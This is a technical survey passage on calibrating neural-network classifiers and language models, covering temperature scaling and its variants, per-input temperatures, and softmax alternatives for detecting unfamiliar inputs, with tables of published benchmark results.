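Giving each class its own scale must change some predictions. If the scales are 1, 2 and 1, the logits (4, 3, 0) become (4, 6, 0) and the prediction switches from the first class to the second. Such a switch can correct an error if the network systematically gives one class too low a score. For classifiers that are already very accurate, Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling, because there is little to gain from changing predictions. A method that is more flexible than temperature scaling but never changes predictions has to be nonlinear.

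### Temperature and the Lipschitz constant

One can train the network with a limit on how steeply the logits change with the input, instead of rescaling them after training. The network's Lipschitz constant is a bound on this steepness. If the constant is 5, moving the input by 0.1 moves the logit vector by at most 0.5. Dividing the logits by T also divides the constant by T.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, use this link to train networks that need no temperature afterwards. Networks with a known Lipschitz constant come with a guarantee against small changes to the input. If the network classifies an input correctly, no change smaller than the following distance can alter the prediction:

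margin / (√2 × Lipschitz constant)

The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. With a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the guaranteed distance is 2.12. Setting T = 2 halves both the margin and the constant, to 1.5 and 0.5, so the distance is still 2.12. Temperature scaling improves calibration but doesn't make the network more robust.

Training with a different constant is not the same as rescaling a finished network, because the constraint affects which features the network learns. Chiron and colleagues trained networks with a range of constants and found the lowest ECE at about 32. When they trained a network with a constant of 1 and rescaled its logits, the best factor was only about 1.85. They attribute the difference mainly to the tightly constrained network's lower accuracy, since a less accurate network should be less confident.

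The right constant is therefore hard to know in advance, so their method searches for it during training. After each pass through the training data, it fits T on a calibration set and divides the constant by T. If the constant is 40 and the fitted T is 1.25, the next value is 32. The constant settled at the same level from four different starting values, with T close to 1. The method then holds the constant fixed and adds the calibration examples to the training data.

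### Results on image and text classifiers

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling in 2017 on convolutional image classifiers and on networks that classify news articles and film reviews. They held out 5,000 images for calibration on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 25,000 on ImageNet. The table gives the ECE in percent, with 15 bins, for some of the experiments. The last two columns are for vector and matrix scaling, which have more parameters than temperature scaling.

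| Data | Network | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 10.37 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 21.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 13.24 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | no fit |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 6.28 | 1.99 | 2.24 | no fit |
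| 200 bird species | ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
| 20 newsgroups | Deep averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 |
| Reuters news | Deep averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 |
| Film reviews, 5 grades | TreeLSTM | 6.71 | 2.56 | 2.98 | 2.39 |

Fitting the temperature removed most of the calibration error in most of these cases. The exception was Reuters, where the classifier was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of 15 image experiments, and the differences in the other five were small. Guo and colleagues write that it beat every other method on images, which slightly overstates their results.

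More recent results are mixed. Berta and colleagues tested calibration methods on tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements. Their 1,365 experiments covered seven types of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks, on 65 datasets with three test splits each. Temperature scaling reduced the average cross-entropy by 0.015, but when they ranked the methods on each dataset, it was statistically indistinguishable from no calibration. Most of the models had stopped training when their loss on validation data was lowest, which may have left little for a single temperature to correct.

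The same experiments uncovered a fault in the original code that Guo and colleagues published. Its search sometimes failed to converge, and it increased average cross-entropy by 0.028. Guo and colleagues fixed the code after Berta and colleagues reported the problem. Earlier comparisons that used the faulty version may have underestimated temperature scaling.

Underconfident networks need a temperature below 1. Huang (2026), in *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation*, studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. These networks tend to be underconfident. On Cora, a citation graph, temperature scaling cut the cross-entropy of one network from 0.629 to 0.564. On a graph of computer products sold by Amazon, it left the cross-entropy of the same type of network unchanged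 at 0.428. A method with a separate temperature for each node reduced it to 0.385, so that network was miscalibrated in a way that one temperature could not correct.

These studies don't show how much temperature scaling helps the largest recent image classifiers. Berta and colleagues also tested image networks, but they used stored logits from architectures of the same generation as the ones Guo and colleagues tested.

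### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

Nothing guarantees that one temperature is enough. Berta and colleagues show this with classes whose features follow normal distributions. Suppose a classifier computes one score for two equally common classes. The scores are normally distributed, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first class, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 in the second. A score of −5 is then about 17 times as likely to come from the second class, because its scores are more spread out, so the correct probability for that class is 0.94. If the classifier treats the score as a logit for the second class, it gives that class a probability below 0.5 at any temperature.

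In this setting, the correct log-odds are a quadratic function of the score. With several classes, the correction is generally a quadratic function of all the logits. If every class has the same spread, the quadratic part cancels and a linear function is enough.

Several methods offer more flexibility than a single temperature:

- **Vector scaling** gives each class its own scale and offset.
- **Matrix scaling** also lets each new logit depend on all the old ones, through a full matrix W.
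- **Dirichlet calibration** has the same form as matrix scaling but starts from the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the logits. Its original version also penalises large offsets and large off-diagonal entries.

The number of parameters grows quickly with the number of classes.

| Method | Parameters | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector | 2K | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
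| Matrix or Dirichlet | K(K + 1) | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |
| Quadratic | K³ + K² + K | 1,110 | 1,010,100 | about 1 billion |

On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues fitted the 10,100 parameters of matrix scaling to only 5,000 images. Matrix scaling overfit those images, and the ECE of ResNet-110 rose from 16.5% to 25.5%. Vector scaling did not overfit, but it did no better than temperature scaling because the fitted scales were nearly the same for every class. They concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was essentially one-dimensional.

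Berta and colleagues argue that the problem with matrix scaling is how it is fitted. Their version first applies temperature scaling to bring the logits of different classifiers to a common scale. It then fits a matrix and offsets, with a penalty for departing from the identity matrix and from zero offsets. The penalty increases with the number of classes and decreases with the number of calibration examples. With little data, the result stays close to plain temperature scaling.

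The next table shows how much each method changed the cross-entropy on test data. Negative numbers are improvements. Cross-entropy is a suitable measure because it also penalises any loss of accuracy from changed predictions.

| Method | Average over 1,365 tabular experiments | ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −0.015 | −0.602 |
| Vector | −0.005 | −0.598 |
| Vector, regularised | −0.017 | −0.608 |
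| Matrix | +0.064 | +35.361 |
| Dirichlet | −0.009 | +0.400 |
| Matrix, regularised | −0.021 | −0.608 |

On the tabular data, regularised matrix scaling was the only method that did significantly better than all the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dirichlet calibration. Its inventors recommend choosing the strength of its penalties separately for each dataset, but Berta and colleagues used the default values because the method was already about 70 times slower than theirs.

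For most of the image networks, regularised matrix scaling improved only slightly on a single temperature. The exception was LeNet-5 on CIFAR-100, where matrix scaling reduced the cross-entropy by 0.273, compared with 0.134 for temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues considered matrix scaling too large to fit for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Regularised vector scaling, which fits 2,000 numbers for that many classes, lowered the loss of ResNet-152 on ImageNet by 0.049, compared with 0.047 for temperature scaling, which fits one.

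### A separate temperature for each input

Another way to add flexibility is to predict a temperature for each input. This keeps the order of each input's logits, so the predicted class never changes. It does not contradict the theorem of Mattei and Loureiro, because the method is no longer linear when T depends on the input.

Qian and colleagues observe that such methods often train an additional neural network but struggle to beat a single temperature consistently. They suggest that temperature scaling does well because it rarely overfits. They also aim to keep their own method simple. It applies a curved function to the logits and limits the function's slope so that it evens out predictions in the same sense as temperature scaling.

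Huang's method for graphs computes each node's temperature from 11 descriptors, such as the node's confidence and the share of its neighbours with the same predicted class. Its 12 parameters are one weight per descriptor and a constant. A penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and if they were all zero, every node would have the same temperature. Cross-validation on the calibration set determines the penalty's strength.

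Across seven graphs and two types of network, this reduced the cross-entropy by 1.8% relative to temperature scaling. Methods that computed the temperature from the node's entropy or logits alone reduced it by 0.7% and 0.4% respectively, so most of the improvement came from information about the graph. In 114 of 210 runs, the penalty selected by cross-validation was so strong that the temperatures were almost constant.

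Larger calibrators were less reliable. On a graph of photographic products, a single temperature gave one network a cross-entropy of 0.288, and Huang's method gave 0.278. Two methods that predict temperatures with additional graph networks raised the cross-entropy to 0.404 and 0.444. A third, based on graph wavelets, gave the lowest, 0.264, so extra flexibility can help if the fit is stable.

Huang then fixed the method and tested it on graphs he had not used before. The method had lower cross-entropy than temperature scaling in all six main comparisons, but its average rank for ECE was only about 8th out of 13 methods. Temperatures that vary between inputs can improve the probabilities overall without making the top-class confidence better calibrated.

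### Two kinds of calibration in language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, a softmax assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The model is therefore a classifier with very many classes, and its next-token probabilities can be well or poorly calibrated. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter is also its confidence in the answer.

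Single-token probabilities are not enough to measure a model's confidence in longer answers, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have the same meaning but different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, on questions where the most common answer has a 70% share, that answer should be correct 70% of the time.

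Earlier studies found that base models, which have had only their initial training on text, are usually calibrated for the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why whole answers can be calibrated too. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is correct for only 60% of the questions. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the cross-entropy. Training with cross-entropy should therefore remove such errors if the correction is easy to learn.

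The correction is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how often it will give each answer. It does not need to identify the correct answer at that point.

If this argument is right, reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought can each break semantic calibration. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers instead of minimising cross-entropy, so nothing pushes the shares towards the true frequencies. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, and on a hard problem the final answer often depends on steps it has not yet written.

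Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, and their size made little difference. Models further trained to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

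In a comparison of three versions of one model with 7 billion parameters, the base version and a version trained on example answers with cross-entropy were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had additional training with direct preference optimisation, was much more overconfident. Direct preference optimisation increases the probability of answers that people preferred over others. This suggests that the change of training objective causes the overconfidence, rather than training on instructions itself.

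On mathematics problems, chain-of-thought instead made base models underconfident. The most common answer was almost always correct on the easier problems, but its share was well below 100% because many attempts went wrong. Instruction-trained models with chain-of-thought were underconfident on the easier problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

To check the explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five base models to predict the distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose add-ons predicted this distribution well also tended to be well calibrated.

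The evidence on next-token calibration is more limited. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer, was badly miscalibrated on questions scored from its token probabilities. Chain-of-thought does not change a model's weights, so there is no obvious reason for it to worsen the calibration of a base model's next-token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues measured its effect only on whole answers.

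### Fitted temperatures for language models

A single temperature of 2.5 largely restored the 2022 RLHF model's calibration on several tests. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* cautions that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause errors that a temperature cannot correct.

Later results with a single temperature were less encouraging. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted one to chat models from 2023 using a general collection of instructions and answers, then tested the models on other tasks. They also trained one extra network layer to predict a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal features. The table gives the ECE for two of the models.

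| Model and test | No calibration | One temperature | Vector scaling | Temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.324 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.499 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.252 | 0.254 |
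| Qwen-7b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.369 | 0.165 |

MMLU is multiple-choice, and the other two tests require free-form answers. Xie and colleagues argue that a single temperature works poorly because only a few tokens in a reply contain the facts. The fit depends mostly on the other tokens, which may need a different correction.

Part of the gain came from a change in the loss. When the model's top token was wrong, Xie and colleagues used a target that gave every token equal probability, instead of giving the correct token a probability of 1. With ordinary cross-entropy, per-token temperatures lowered the ECE on MMLU only to 0.226, from 0.270 with one temperature, while the full method reached 0.125. In the moment-matching condition, the new loss replaces the correct token's logit with the average logit over the vocabulary when the prediction is wrong. This average is usually much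 lower, so the fitted temperatures are higher.

Per-token temperatures helped less with a larger model, Llama-2-13b-Chat. On TriviaQA, a single temperature reduced its ECE from 0.150 to 0.065, and per-token temperatures reduced it to 0.061. The single temperature gave a better Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities), 0.185 against 0.200.

*Thermometer* (2024) calibrates a language model on new tasks by training an auxiliary model to set the temperature from the language model's features. The training data are labelled examples from many tasks. Each training step updates the auxiliary model on a batch from one randomly chosen task, so that what it learns is not specific to any one of them.

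None of these results shows that a temperature can restore the semantic calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues measured. For free-form answers, Xie and colleagues computed confidence by averaging the token probabilities in a single reply, not by counting how often the model gave the same answer. A single temperature also moves confidence in only one direction, so it could not correct a model that is underconfident on easy mathematics problems and overconfident on hard ones.

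Raising the temperature at every token can even make the whole text less random, which is the opposite of the intended effect. Mattei and Loureiro give an example with two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 with a probability of 0.51. If it is 1, the second is also 1 with a probability of 0.51, but if the first is 0, the second is almost certainly 0. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the first token less predictable, but it also makes that token more likely to be 0, which leaves almost no randomness in the second. The entropy of the whole sequence therefore falls from 1.077 to 1.053. Dividing the log-probabilities of complete sequences by T would avoid this, but it requires a sum over every possible sequence, which is impractical for real language models.

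## Temperature and other softmax changes on shifted and unfamiliar inputs

A temperature fitted on familiar inputs makes the average confidence on those inputs about right. It cannot do the same for unfamiliar inputs, because raising T only moves the probabilities towards an even split among the known classes. For the cat photograph's logits (4, 1, 0), the confidence is 0.736 at T = 2 and 0.373 at T = 20, and approaches 1/3 as T grows. If a photograph of a car produced the same logits, all three classes would be wrong and any confidence above zero would be too high, but no temperature can lower the confidence below 1/K.

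Temperature scaling also uses the same temperature for every input, so the photographs with logits (4, 1, 0) and (−2, −5, −6) still get identical probabilities at any temperature.

### Calibration as the data shift

Covariate shift causes a related problem, even though the correct class is still a known one. In the earlier example, the best temperature was 1.98, which gave a confidence of 0.739 for an accuracy of 74%. Suppose fog lowers the accuracy to 50% but leaves the differences between the logits unchanged. The confidence stays at 0.739, so the ECE rises to 0.24. A temperature of about 5 would correct this, but it would also cut the confidence on clear photographs to 0.50. Kang and colleagues found that predictions often become more cautious as inputs become less familiar. However, confidence may still fall more slowly than accuracy.

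Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, fitted T on unshifted validation data and then tested the networks on increasingly shifted data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 types of image corruption, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. The temperature-scaled networks had a low ECE on lightly corrupted images, but it rose considerably as the corruption increased.

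Temperature scaling was still much better than no scaling on these images, but ensembles did better on heavily corrupted images. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks (here ten) trained from different random starting weights. The networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction, whereas a fixed temperature is the same for every input. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not have the same effect, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its size alone.

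Temperature scaling did worse on other data. On rotated or displaced MNIST digits, it had a worse Brier score than nearly every other method except the unscaled network. On advertising records in which Ovadia and colleagues replaced some categorical values with random ones, it had a worse Brier score than even the unscaled network. Lower confidence normally helps on shifted data, so the fitted temperature was probably below 1 here.

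The evidence is mixed on whether temperature scaling increases uncertainty on unknown classes. It gave the highest entropy of all the methods when the CIFAR-10 networks received photographs of house numbers, but it did not noticeably increase uncertainty on newsgroup messages about topics outside the training set. High entropy on unknown inputs is not enough to detect them, because a temperature above 1 raises the entropy of known inputs too.

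In 2025, Qian and colleagues tested whether a fitted temperature helps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They used five networks trained on CIFAR-100 and fitted the temperature on 8,000 images. They then mixed 2,000 other CIFAR-100 images with 2,000 photographs of either house numbers or classrooms, and ranked them all by entropy. Temperature scaling improved AUROC for all five networks, but by less than it improved ECE.

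### A very high temperature as a detector

With two classes, a temperature cannot change the AUROC, because confidence depends only on the size of the difference between the two logits and always increases with it. With three or more classes, a temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. For example, at temperature 1, a known input with logits (6, 4, −4) has a confidence of 0.88, and an unknown input with logits (3, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.91. At temperature 2, the known input has the higher confidence, 0.73 compared with 0.69.

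| T | Confidence, known input | Confidence, unknown input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.691 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.403 |
| 1,000 | 0.3347 | 0.3340 |

At T = 1, the confidence depends mostly on the gap between the two largest logits. This gap is small for the known input, as it might be between dog and cat for a photograph of a dog, so its confidence is lower than the unknown input's. At higher temperatures, the third logit matters more and the order reverses.

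*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) used this effect in a detector called ODIN. ODIN computes the largest softmax probability at a temperature of up to 1,000 and rejects the input if that probability is below a threshold.

An expansion shows what this score measures. Let z_max be the largest logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_max / T) gives

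S = 1 / Σ_i exp(−(z_max − z_i) / T)

When T is much larger than the gaps between the logits, each exponential exp(−u) is close to 1 − u + u²/2, so

S ≈ 1 / (K − (1/T) Σ_i (z_max − z_i) + (1/(2T²)) Σ_i (z_max − z_i)²)

At a very high temperature the squared term is negligible. The sum of the gaps equals K times the difference between z_max and the mean logit, z̄, which leaves

S ≈ 1/K + (z_max − z̄) / (K T)

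The score therefore ranks inputs by how far the largest logit lies above the average logit. In the example, this distance is 4 for the known input and 2 for the unknown one. Adding a constant to every logit does not change this distance, so ODIN still does not depend on the overall level of the logits, unlike the energy score covered in the next section.

Liang and colleagues found that the largest logit tends to exceed the others by more on known images than on unknown ones. The squared term makes detection harder. Among images with the same average gap between the largest logit and the rest, the remaining logits are usually more spread out for known images, because a dog, for example, resembles a cat but not a truck. This spread increases the squared term, which lowers the score. Raising the temperature T shrinks the squared term faster than the linear one, so detection improves at first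 and then levels off above a T of about 100.

ODIN also alters the image before scoring it. It computes how the score depends on each pixel, then moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the score. The scores of known images usually rise more than those of unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, with both steps. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small images from 200 ImageNet classes.

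| Known classes | Unknown images | Softmax confidence | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 82.2 | 44.3 |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1 | 81.1 |

ODIN made little difference in the last row, where the unknown images came from the same collection as the known ones. The other results may be somewhat optimistic, because Liang and colleagues chose T and the size of the pixel changes using 1,000 images from each unknown dataset. They report that the choice of tuning dataset did not seem to matter.

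ODIN's scores don't work as probabilities. With ten classes and T = 1,000, an image whose largest logit is 20 above the average gets a score of 0.102. The DenseNet classified 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so a confidence of about 0.10 on all of them would give an ECE of about 0.85. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that calibration needs a much lower temperature. A system can apply both temperatures to the same logits, using the fitted one for the probabilities it reports and the high one to decide whether to reject the input.

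### Bending the logits after training

The homogenizing maps that Qian and colleagues propose replace the straight line of temperature scaling, z/T, with a curve:

g(z) = −(c/a) ln(1 + exp(−a(z − b)))

The softmax then uses g(z_k) in place of z_k. The slope of g is close to c for logits well below b and close to zero for logits well above b, so increasing an already very large logit adds little confidence. The parameter a controls how sharply g bends. If c is at most 1, g never widens the gap between two logits, so it never raises the confidence.

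Qian and colleagues compared fixing c at 1, setting it to 1/T after fitting a temperature T in the usual way, and fitting c freely. All three had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on each of the five CIFAR-100 networks. But the AUROC for detecting unknown images was almost the same as with temperature scaling when c = 1/T, clearly lower when c = 1, and lower still when c was fitted freely. For one network, fitting c freely made predictions more certain, with lower entropy, on 60% of the house-number photographs.

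Unlike temperature scaling, the curve depends on the overall level of the logits, but this does not necessarily help with unfamiliar inputs. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0.5, the logits (4, 1, 0) give a confidence of 0.521 and (−2, −5, −6) give 0.734, while temperature scaling with T = 2 gives 0.736 for both. The curve lowers confidence most when the logits are high, so if unfamiliar inputs produce low logits, it lowers confidence more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones.

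The maps need only two or three fitted numbers and no retraining. The version with c = 1/T made the networks slightly more underconfident than temperature scaling did, and Qian and colleagues say users should consider this if underconfidence is harmful.

### A scale that depends on the input

To lower the confidence on unfamiliar inputs in particular, the scale of the logits has to depend on the input. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, multiply the logits by an estimate of how common the input's features are in the training data:

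p_k = exp(d(h) z_k) / Σ_j exp(d(h) z_j)

Here h is the feature vector that enters the last layer, and d(h) is its estimated probability density, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The density acts as an inverse temperature, so the logits (4, 1, 0) give a confidence of 0.936 when the density is 1 and 0.415 when it is 0.1. Far from the training features, the density approaches zero and the probability of every class approaches 1/K.

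Training has three stages:

1. Train the network with cross-entropy and a penalty that keeps its Lipschitz constant close to 1, so that similar inputs have similar features.
2. Freeze the feature layers and fit a normalizing flow, a network that computes an exact density, to the training features.
3. Retrain the last layer with the density included in the softmax.

The method needs no outlier examples, and each prediction requires only one pass through the network and a density computation. Bui and Liu report that its calibration and accuracy on shifted versions of CIFAR and ImageNet were competitive with those of much slower methods such as ensembles.

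They justify the even split by arguing that equal probabilities minimize the worst-case loss when nothing is known about an unfamiliar input's label. This assumes that the correct label is one of the K classes, which fits covariate shift better than inputs from unknown classes. The density also does not help when an unknown class has nearly the same features as a known one, an overlap that Li and colleagues measured.

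Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krueger (2026) also combine a softmax with a normalizing flow in *GPify*. They tested the method on selective classification, where a classifier may decline to answer, and found it comparable to the best existing methods. It could also help detect adversarial images.

A change to the training loss can have a similar effect without a density model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, propose LogitNorm, which divides the logits by the length of their vector during training:

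loss = −ln( exp(z_y / (τ|z|)) / Σ_j exp(z_j / (τ|z|)) )

Here y is the correct class, |z| is the length of the logit vector and τ is a fixed positive number. Doubling all the logits no longer changes the loss, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the vector's direction. The product τ|z| is a temperature that differs between inputs. After training, the classifier uses an ordinary softmax without dividing the logits by τ|z|.

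The choice of τ matters because the loss cannot fall below ln(1 + (K − 1) exp(−2/τ)). With ten classes and τ = 1, this bound is 0.797, so the probability of the correct class cannot exceed 0.45 in training. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, where the bound is practically zero.

LogitNorm reduced the average FPR95 of softmax confidence over six sets of unknown images from 49.5% to 15.7% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and from 79.8% to 58.5% for one trained on CIFAR-100. The gains varied widely between sets: for the CIFAR-100 network, FPR95 fell from 67.9% to 13.9% on one collection of cropped scene photographs, but only from 81.1% to 80.2% on Places365, another collection of scene photographs.

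LogitNorm's probabilities still need calibration. In one example, a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy gave a confidence of 1.0 to both a known and an unknown image, while one trained with LogitNorm gave 0.66 to the known image and 0.14 to the unknown one. LogitNorm's scores are much easier to separate, but 0.66 is probably too low for a typical CIFAR-10 image, since these networks classify most of them correctly. Wei and colleagues report that LogitNorm with temperature scaling gives better calibration than cross-entropy. LogitNorm adds no computation at test time, but it requires training the network from scratch.

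### A learned divisor

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) treats a softmax probability as the probability that the input is in-distribution and belongs to the class, divided by the probability that it is in-distribution. For an unfamiliar photograph, these might be 0.09 and 0.1, which gives a softmax probability of 0.9 even though both are low.

Their network computes the two parts separately and divides one by the other to get each logit:

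z_k = h_k(x) / g(x)

The divisor g(x) comes from an extra linear layer followed by a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), which keeps it between 0 and 1. The numerator h_k(x) measures how well the features match class k, for example by the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and a learned class vector. The network trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the known classes.

The softmax does not become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, even though g(x) has the form of a temperature. Suppose a familiar photograph has h = (0.90, 0.10, 0) and g = 0.15, and an unfamiliar one has h = (0.45, 0.05, 0) and g = 0.075. Dividing h by g gives both the logits (6, 0.67, 0) and a confidence of 0.993. Only h and g differ between the two, so the detector uses either the largest h_k(x) or g(x) as its score and ignores the softmax probability. These scores can improve detection, but they do not improve the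 calibration of the probabilities.

Nothing forces the network to split the logits this way, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to learn the two probabilities without outlier examples. They expect the split to happen anyway because the numerator is harder to raise for unusual inputs, so training lowers the divisor instead. They report significantly better detection than ODIN and results close to those of methods tuned on unknown images.

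The method needs one extra layer and a new training run. Hsu and colleagues also keep ODIN's pixel changes, but choose the size of the changes by trying six values on known images only. Computing the changes still requires a gradient for every input.

### Distances in place of linear scores

Another approach replaces the exponential function in the softmax. *A t-distribution based operator for enhancing out of distribution robustness* (Antonello and Garner, 2020) starts from a standard derivation of the softmax. If the features of each class are normally distributed, with the same spread for every class, and all classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives exactly the softmax. The tails of a normal distribution shrink so quickly that, even at a point far from two classes, the density of the nearer class is many times larger than that of the other.

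A t-distribution has heavier tails. Using it in the same derivation gives the t-softmax:

p_k = (1 + d_k²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2) / Σ_j (1 + d_j²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

d_k is the distance from the feature vector to the centre of class k, and ν sets how heavy the tails are. Far from all the centres, the ratios between the distances are close to 1, so each class gets a probability close to 1/K. Because the layer computes squared distances, it is not piecewise affine, and the theorem of Hein and colleagues does not apply to it.

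The next table shows the probability of the nearer class for a single feature x, with class centres at −1 and 1. The t-softmax has ν = 1. The last two columns show alternatives that use the plain distance.

| x | Normal distributions | t-softmax | Softmax of minus the distance | Sigmoid of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.833 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.773 | 0.881 | 0.238 |
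| 10 | 1.000 | 0.598 | 0.881 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.510 | 0.881 | 0.0000 |

Using distances as logits does not by itself lower confidence far from the class centres. If each class's logit is minus the distance to its centre, an ordinary softmax gives the same confidence at x = 100 as at the nearer centre, because confidence depends only on the difference between the two distances, which is 2 at both points.

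Antonello and Garner measured detection but not calibration. On a small network trained on pictures of clothing, the t-softmax detected unknown images better than softmax confidence did, but usually not as well as ODIN. On a network trained on handwritten Japanese characters, the t-softmax did about as well as ODIN on most datasets, but most versions of it did worse than softmax confidence when the unknown images showed clothing. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it was much better than softmax confidence at detecting random noise but worse at detecting photographs of scenes. Its guaranteed behaviour far from the data may therefore help little with realistic images, whose features need not lie far from the class centres.

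The t-softmax requires a new last layer and retraining, but it took 0.44 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.58 for ODIN, which needs a gradient and a second pass through the network. Accuracy was slightly lower on clothing and slightly higher on the characters.

### One yes-or-no question per class

The last column of the table belongs to a method that abandons the shared denominator. A one-vs-all classifier has a separate sigmoid for each class:

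p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

Its loss adds up a yes-or-no cross-entropy for every class:

loss = −ln p_y − Σ_{k≠y} ln(1 − p_k)

Each output is trained to be high for its own class and low for the others, and the outputs need not sum to one. The logits (4, 1, 0) give (0.982, 0.731, 0.500), while (−2, −5, −6) give (0.119, 0.007, 0.002). The overall level of the logits now matters, and all the outputs can be low at once.

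The sigmoid outputs may still be high for an unfamiliar input, because the negative examples in training all come from other known classes. For example, a sigmoid trained to separate cats from dogs and horses was not trained to reject cars. In a ReLU network, if a logit keeps rising as the input moves outward along a ray, its sigmoid output still approaches 1.

Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, tested this method together with a version based on distances:

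p_k = 2 / (1 + exp(d_k))

This equals 1 at the centre of class k and falls to zero with distance. On corrupted CIFAR images, plain sigmoids and the distance version both had a lower ECE than softmax at similar accuracy, and the distance version had the lowest, especially under heavy corruption. On a task that sorts requests to a digital assistant into 150 types, the ECE was 0.079 for softmax, 0.078 for plain sigmoids and 0.052 for the distance version. The distance version had an accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 90.2% for softmax.

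The results for detecting unknown classes were quite different. The table gives the AUROC in percent for a Wide ResNet, using softmax and sigmoid confidence as scores.

| Known classes | Unknown images | Softmax | Plain sigmoids | Distance sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 84.5 | 68.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 70.3 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
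| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 64.2 | 67.0 | 59.7 |

The large gains for plain sigmoids on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to a weak baseline. Wei and colleagues report an AUROC of 93.5% for softmax confidence on images of house numbers, using a smaller Wide ResNet trained on the same data.

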